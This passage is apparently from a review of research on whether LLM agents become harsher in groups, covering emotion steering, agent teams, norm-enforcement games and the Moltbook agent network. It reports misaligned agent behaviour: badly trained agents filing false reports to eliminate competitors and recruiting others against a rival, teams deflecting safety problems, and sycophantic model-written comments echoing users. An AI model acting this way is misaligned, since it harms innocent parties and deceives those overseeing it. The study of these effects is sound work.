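If angry discussion led to harsher sanctions, anger in a model's text or internal state should make it more punitive. *Sparks of Rationality* tested part of this idea by making models respond as if they were angry. The researchers either prompted the model to take on the emotion or added a pattern associated with anger to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text.

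The models read short cases of negligence or wrongdoing. In one, a salesman sold a used car with a defect he knew about, and the buyer later paid $1,000 to repair it. The models rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the person was to blame and that the punishment should be severe. Qwen3 recommended more severe punishment when steered towards anger, as people do when angry. Changing the activations of models that reasoned before answering tended to raise their ratings of blame and punishment. With reasoning turned off, the effect was weaker in some models and disappeared or reversed in others.

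So anger can make a model more severe even when the facts of the case stay the same, and a furious message from another reviewer could plausibly have the same effect. But receiving an angry message differs from being told to be angry. In a gambling task from the same study, a model wrote in its reasoning that the user wanted it to show fear, so it should avoid the gamble. A model told to be angry may likewise be playing the part of an angry judge. Changing a model's activations avoids that problem, but reviewers can't change each other's activations.

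It is also unclear whether the steering produced moral outrage or something broader. Anger makes people less generous to those on welfare, but steering the models towards anger often made them recommend more public assistance. The researchers suggest that the anger they induced might mix hostility towards a person with outrage at injustice, or even with compassion. If so, the same steering could make a model harsher on a dishonest salesman and kinder to his victim.

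The ratings cost the models no money, but rejecting an offer in the study's ultimatum game did. In this game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to deprive the proposer of $8. Qwen3 rejected more unfair offers when the researchers steered it towards sadness or disgust. They didn't test anger in this game, so the study doesn't show whether anger makes models give up money to punish someone.

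A sense of unfairness can also spread between agents without leading to punishment. In a second experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 104 GPT-4o agents formed a network, and a fifth of them bore unequal burdens for the same task. By the tenth round, most agents reported more unfairness, including many with no extra burden. They then became less willing to help others. The agents could not punish anyone, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have. But withdrawing help is at least as natural a response to injustice as attacking whoever caused it.

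### When everyone leaves it to someone else

Groups can also fail to act against a wrong that each member would have noticed alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that teams of agents acted less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less obliged to act because others could. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. The idea of diffusion of responsibility goes back to experiments on bystanders in emergencies, and sociologists have used similar explanations for disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

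Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably solve the problem, but naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. More discussion is therefore not enough to make agents enforce a rule if none of them has the job of enforcing it.

The study measured how agents dealt with problems in their work, not whether they punished a wrongdoer, and a team that overlooks a software fault might still be severe with someone who lied. If the findings do apply to moderation, less checking could lead to either too little punishment or too much. If five reviewers each assume that another will deal with the false citations, the contributor keeps posting. But if one reviewer accuses her and the other four assume that somebody has opened the source, they may ban her for accurate citations.

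Rehm's simulated fishery is a more direct example of agents doing too little, because the agents voted down the removals their community needed to survive.

### When punishing pays

Agents over-enforce most readily when they gain from another agent's removal. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), agents competed to market products on social media, answer chatbot users or catch fish in a shared lake. They had rules to follow and could report anyone who broke them. In the simplest version, one report removed its target, who then earned nothing for the rest of the game.

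Half the agents came from a version of Qwen3-Next that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. That training didn't involve reports or competition, yet these agents broke more rules and filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot games. As a result, agents that followed the rules lost their places almost as fast as agents that broke them. But in the fishing game, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt think this is because over-fishing harms everyone who uses the lake, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting the real culprits. A marketing agent, however, gains when any rival is removed, even one that followed the rules.

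Some of the "false" reports may have been justified, because the program that decided who had broken a rule missed real violations more often than it flagged false ones. Even so, the difference between the games suggests that self-interest caused many of the reports. Also, only the badly trained agents explicitly mentioned using reports to eliminate competitors in their written reasoning. An observer who saw only a rising number of bans might mistake this self-interest for outrage spreading from agent to agent.

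Ye and Steinhardt's best system tracked how reliable each agent's reports had been and imposed growing penalties for repeated false reports. It removed half as many innocent agents as the simple system while removing the same share of guilty ones. Escalating penalties can therefore protect innocent agents when applied to false accusers.

Together, these experiments suggest that the direction depends largely on who pays for enforcement and who benefits:

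| Situation | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| Everyone benefits from enforcement, but whoever acts bears the cost | Too little, as each waits for the others |
| Several agents each punish in full without coordinating | Too much in total, even if each penalty is reasonable |
| The punisher gains from removing the target | Too much, including false accusations |
| One agent has clear responsibility for enforcement | Less neglect, but more depends on that agent's own leaning |

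A panel of moderators that must decide one contributor's case is clearly responsible for it, so it is less likely to ignore her altogether. The moderators would have a reason to be too harsh if they competed with her for readers, or if the site judged them by how many violations they caught.

### From making a rule to punishing someone

Agents may also have to decide together what the rules should be. In Hota and Jokinen's *NomicLaw* (2025), agents faced dilemmas such as who should be held responsible for a self-driving car's collision. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, argued for it and voted for one of the proposals. An agent earned ten points if its proposal won.

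Groups of ten different models often failed to agree, and a quarter of their rounds ended without a winner. Agents in groups of five copies of one model voted for their own proposals more often. Llama 2 did so 87% of the time in these groups, while no model did so more than 44% of the time in mixed groups. Copies were also more likely to vote for an agent that had just voted for them, doing so 45% of the time, compared with 16% in mixed groups. Part of each difference comes from group size, since an agent choosing at random would pick any given proposal one time in five in the small groups and one time in ten in the large ones.

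Agents don't simply agree when they write rules, at least when they earn points for winning. A panel of copies of one model could propose several penalties without a majority for any. The copies' arguments varied less than their votes. They appealed overwhelmingly to justice and legality, while mixed groups paid more attention to harm and accountability when the case called for it. But an appeal to justice can support either a heavy penalty or a fair hearing, and Hota and Jokinen didn't measure how severe the laws were.

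*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to combining a collective decision with a costly sanction. Its agents shared a fishery, proposed short written norms and voted for one. Each agent then read about a few others' recent behaviour and decided alone whether to pay to punish any of them. In tests that removed parts of this design, groups that voted on a norm but couldn't learn from others' results lasted 27 rounds on average, compared with 16 for groups that could do neither. The shared norm seems to have helped, but the agents never discussed an offender. They also couldn't choose how heavily to punish, so a penalty could not grow.

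Pressure to punish could spread through a group if agents penalised anyone who refused to join in. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) built this into a game where diners split the bill and some order expensive meals at the others' expense. Agents called moralists scolded the expensive diners and also anyone who failed to scold them. The researchers wrote this strategy into the moralists' prompts, so the game can't show whether agents would start punishing this way on their own.

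None of these experiments tests whether group discussion changes the size of the penalty agents choose for a particular offender when they must give something up to impose it. The bench of three judges discussed a prison sentence, but nobody served it and the judges gave up nothing to impose it. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could send messages before filing reports, and a few of the badly trained ones tried to recruit others to report a rival. But without a matching game in which agents can't send messages, it is hard to tell whether messaging affected the number of reports.

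The public goods game could supply the missing test. Three agents see that a fourth has kept its tokens, and each privately writes down how many punishment points it would assign. Some groups then discuss the fourth agent's conduct, while in others each agent only reconsiders it alone. Afterwards, every agent pays for the points it assigns. If the agents that talked went from two points each to five while the others stayed at two, discussion would have led to harsher punishment. But the agents that talked might instead agree that one of them should assign five points and the rest none, which would lower the total penalty from six points to five.

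## Condemnation and conflict on a social network of agents

In the games and mock trials, researchers chose the offence, the penalties and the number of agents. On Moltbook, a discussion site for agents that opened in late January 2026, tens of thousands of agents could post about anything, quarrel and vote one another down. Researchers found hostile threads and many complaints on the site, but few long exchanges in which condemnation could grow. People prompted an unknown share of the posts.

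### How the site works

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents write posts, comment on other agents' posts, and vote posts and comments up or down. An agent's karma is a running score of the approval it has received. Most agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act from its owner's computer and run on a schedule. The owner can describe the agent's personality in one file. Another file, which the agent fetches from Moltbook at each visit, lists things to do there, such as reading the feed and perhaps commenting. The site's operators can therefore change what thousands of agents do by editing that file.

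Moltbook became famous within days, when screenshots appeared to show agents founding a religion and plotting against their owners. Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. The site is still running, and it reported 2.92 million registered agents on 1 October, when the Brazilian magazine Exame sampled its posts for *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Ten accounts had written 52% of the sampled posts since June, compared with 6% when the site first went viral. The topics had shifted from consciousness and religion to agent engineering and security. Most research on Moltbook covers its first weeks, so it describes a more varied site than today's.

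### How angry the posts were

In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) ran an emotion classifier on 232,000 posts from the first 12 days. Anger was the top emotion in 63 of them, or 0.03%. A second classifier rated two thirds of the posts neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. The researchers suggest this reflects the models' training, which discourages hostile language.

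The figure for anger probably understates condemnation. The classifier had 28 categories, so it may have labeled milder disapproval as something other than anger. It also covered only posts, while people on Reddit are most hostile in comments.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, labelled 2.5 million posts and comments and rated 3.1% of them toxic, meaning they contained insults, harassment or hate speech. That is about a hundred times the share Brach and colleagues found for anger, but a post can be insulting without sounding angry. Zerhoudi and colleagues also classed 27.6% of items as unsafe, but that category includes scams and manipulation, so it is a poor measure of outrage.

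An exchange from the site's first week shows that hostility isn't the same as condemnation. One agent posted a meditation on existence that drew on Heraclitus. According to Mediafax's *Moltbook*, another agent swore at it and called it a chatbot that had read some Wikipedia and now thought itself deep. The reply was hostile, but it wasn't moral outrage, because the post hadn't wronged anyone.

### Conflict that clusters without climbing

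In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month. They used a language model to find conflict, which they defined as open antagonism towards another agent. Agents' posts contained conflict about as often as people's posts on Reddit, but agents' comments contained it far less often than people's.

Conflict tended to cluster in certain threads. Under posts with conflict, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% under posts without it. When an early comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were also hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but most hostile comments got no reply, and the replies they did get were mostly neutral.

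Even if one hostile comment does cause others, the quarrel need not grow. Suppose that every hostile comment gets exactly one reply, and that its hostility raises the chance of a hostile reply by the full 14.8 percentage points. A hundred hostile comments would then cause about 15 more, those 15 would cause about two, and the total would settle at

100 / (1 − 0.148) ≈ 117

A quarrel would keep growing only if each hostile comment caused at least one more on average. A hostile post can still collect many hostile comments, because it may have dozens of direct replies. A hostile post with 20 comments would have about two more hostile ones than a calm post with the same number. These figures count hostile comments but don't measure how hostile they are, so they could miss an argument in which a few agents became steadily harsher.

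The clustering could also occur without contagion. For example, a network might have 100 posts about politics, 40 of them hostile, and 900 posts about software, 18 of them hostile. If 20% of comments on politics and 2% of comments on software were hostile, whatever the tone of the post, and every post got the same number of comments, then 14.4% of comments under hostile posts would be hostile, compared with 3.1% under calm ones. These rates are close to those on Moltbook, although no agent in the example influences another.

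Topics on the real site did differ this much. Zerhoudi and colleagues rated 35.6% of political items toxic, but only 0.5% of technology items. Politics accounted for 0.3% of the site, so it can't explain the whole pattern, but other divisive subjects could have the same effect. Comparing hostile and calm posts on the same subject would help. Placing a hostile comment in some threads at random and leaving similar threads alone would be better still.

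Some of the apparent contagion may also come from agents that follow up their own comments. In 39.5% of threads with comments, a single agent other than the post's author wrote more than half of the comments. If such an agent opens with an insult and keeps insulting people, the thread becomes hostile without hostility spreading from one agent to another.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that toxic comments depend more on the commenter than on the post, because only 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts. But if about 3% of posts were toxic, as on the site overall, that share is roughly ten times what chance would produce, and toxic posts still received far more toxic comments per post than other posts did.

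Hardly any comments got replies, hostile or not. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the checklist, which didn't tell agents to look for responses to their posts until about 1 March. The new instruction made no clear difference in its first four days, though, so the checklist may not be the whole explanation. Feng and colleagues interpret the lack of replies to hostile comments as restraint, but that interpretation doesn't hold for agents that never read the comments.

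Agents on Moltbook rarely had the repeated exchanges that a spiral of condemnation requires, so the lack of escalation there is weak evidence about five moderators who must read and answer one another until they agree.

### Whether upvotes taught agents anything

People on Twitter expressed slightly more outrage after others had rewarded their earlier outrage with likes. Upvotes could also lead agents to express more outrage if the reward has a lasting effect on them.

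Feng and colleagues looked for effects of reward in 9,214 agents that each had a persona, a written description of their character or interests. They measured how similar in meaning each agent's posts were to its persona before and after its most upvoted post. Similarity fell for 71% of the agents, and the average dropped from 0.345 to 0.256, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

The drift score measures how far agents moved from their personas, not what they moved towards, so it doesn't show that they learned outrage. An agent that describes itself as a gardener drifts from its persona whether it starts denouncing other agents or writing about compilers. Over half of all posts in the dataset were commands for creating units of a digital token. An agent that introduced itself, collected some upvotes and then began issuing these commands would show a large drift without condemning anyone.

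It is also unclear whether upvotes caused the drift, because agents' activity moved away from their personas over time anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between activity and persona fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh, whether or not anyone had upvoted them. Splitting an agent's history at almost any point might therefore show a decline. To isolate the effect of upvotes, researchers would need to compare rewarded agents with others that had been on the site just as long but had received few upvotes.

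The most popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their greatest success, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that approval encouraged them. But the share was about 35% among less popular agents, and popular agents may simply have stayed on the site longer.

Moltbook's votes were a poor guide to what other agents valued. More than half of posts and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that upvotes rose more slowly than the size of the discussion, unlike on human sites. A post that started a huge argument would therefore not have earned proportionally more upvotes.

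Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Because these accounts wrote so much, they averaged only about 0.3 upvotes per item. None of these studies tested whether approval for outraged posts led agents to express more outrage, as Brady and colleagues tested for people.

### Complaints without penalties

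On 9 February, agents published more than 356,000 token commands, which made up 96% of that day's posts. In communities that weren't about tokens, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the commands, of which 305 were complaints. One agent complained that its feed was "90% JSON blobs", referring to the format of the commands. Agents also complained in half of the 60 communities that discussed the commands but hadn't received any. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents actively enforce their norms.

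Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 5,712 comments for cautioning words such as "unsafe" and "risky", and found them more often under posts that gave instructions than under other posts. Insults were rare under both kinds of post. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, report "no evidence" that agents enforced norms.

These studies disagree mainly because they count different things as enforcement:

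| Study | What counted | Finding | Cost to the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Posts objecting to token spam | 305 complaints among 886 reactions | None |
| Manik and Wang | Comments containing words of caution | More common under posts that give instructions | None |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Corrective action such as downvotes | On posts, 19,340 downvotes against 3.2 million upvotes | A lower score |

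All three findings can be true, because agents can condemn a wrong in a complaint without using a downvote to penalise whoever did it. Downvotes were even rarer on comments, with 1,084 across 6.7 million. Downvotes typically make up 10 to 20% of votes on Reddit.

Even the verbal evidence is weaker than the term "norm enforcement" suggests. The dataset that Feng and colleagues used contains almost 600,000 token commands, or about 2,000 for each complaint they counted. Manik and Wang treated any post with words such as "use", "run" or "should" as giving instructions, so even a harmless tip counts as an instruction. An agent that calls something "risky" in a comment may be agreeing with a warning in the post. The complaints show that agents sometimes object to what others do, but neither study measured whether one objection made the next one harsher.

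The rarity of downvotes on Moltbook may reflect missing instructions more than leniency. The site's checklist for agents had no voting step before March, and agents mostly followed the checklist. When a new version included an instruction to upvote whatever they enjoyed, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. A panel instructed to choose a penalty could behave very differently.

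A single agent imposed the heaviest sanctions on Moltbook. According to Mediafax, the site's founder, Matt Schlicht, let his own agent, Clawd Clawderberg, run much of the site, and it deleted spam and banned users by itself. If it had become harsher over time, that would have been a change in one moderator, not escalation through group discussion.

### How much of it people prompted

Accounts of Moltbook differ on whether its agents acted alone. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the site as having no human users in the loop, while *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that it doesn't restrict human participation. In the site's first days, a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Even without the flaw, owners could tell their agents what to write.

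Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, argues that people were behind most of the behaviour that made the site famous, including its manifestos against humanity. The argument starts with the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and prompts from a person should make those intervals less regular. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average length.

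Suppose the gaps between one agent's posts are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another's are 1, 1, 1 and 13. Both average four hours, but the coefficient of variation is about 0.2 for the first and 1.3 for the second. Li treats values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% fell in the autonomous range and 54.8% in the human-influenced range. The other 82% of authors had too few posts to classify.

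The security flaw also created a natural experiment when Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% after it. Li infers that people had been sustaining these posts.

That is plausible, but the drop doesn't prove it. All the viral themes became less common after the shutdown, including the phrase "my human", whose use fell almost fourfold. Li attributes that phrase to the site's own suggestions, not to prompting by owners. The novelty may also have worn off, or different agents may have come back. Li also describes the restart inconsistently, saying in one place that human-operated agents returned first and in another that regular posting surged because scheduled agents resumed before their owners did.

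Irregular timing can also come from software. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still on the site near the end of their study and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Many acted more than once a minute, far too often for a person to be prompting each action. This doesn't refute Li's classification, because they counted comments as well as posts, while Li used only posts. Moltbook also shortened the recommended interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study, and an agent that followed both instructions could look irregular for that reason alone. Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to check the method against.

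Human prompting matters less for some questions than for others. If an owner tells an agent to insult humanity and 50 agents respond on their own schedules, their replies are still evidence of how agents react to hostility. If owners are also prompting the replies, people are quarrelling through their agents. Feng and colleagues treat people as passive observers, so their conflict figures don't distinguish between these cases. In Li's data, about 97% of anti-human content was in posts, not comments, so other agents don't seem to have taken up the theme in conversation. The posts are therefore poor evidence that agents persuaded one another to hate humans, whether people or agents wrote them.

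### Polite wording and firmer positions

Political comments can become more extreme in opinion while becoming calmer in tone. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) compared comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberals' comments became more liberal and conservatives' more conservative. The shift was large enough to move a typical member of either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. The average comment also became less toxic and less hostile.

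Wang and colleagues attribute the political shift to sycophancy. Comments that a model had probably helped write were more likely to echo the position of the post they answered. This strengthened agreement within each side more than it softened disagreement between sides. The researchers couldn't observe who used a model, so they estimated it from features such as a comment's length and how predictable its wording was. Hostility also fell in comments that people seem to have written unaided, which may mean a politer tone spread or something else changed at the same time.

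These were people using models, not agents talking among themselves, but the combination resembles the discussions of moral dilemmas in which agents' ratings shifted without emotional language to explain the change. Five moderators could politely agree on a permanent ban, and a classifier that detects anger would miss it. The Moltbook studies didn't have agents rate an offence or propose a penalty, so the rarity of anger there doesn't show that the agents' judgments stayed mild.

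Agents can spread emotion when their instructions give them emotions to express. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) built small simulated crowds in which each agent had a personality and could see and hear those nearby. Every few seconds, a language model read a description of each agent's surroundings and chose how pleasant and how agitated the agent should feel, along with its expression and movements. Alarm spread outwards from the first frightened agents and then levelled off, even though no formula copied feelings from one agent to another.

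Whether a provocation caused anger or fear depended on the personalities in the prompts. The spread of emotion also depended on which of four language models controlled the agents, because personality affected some models more than others. The agents had to update an emotional state at every step, which a moderator reviewing false citations would not have to do.
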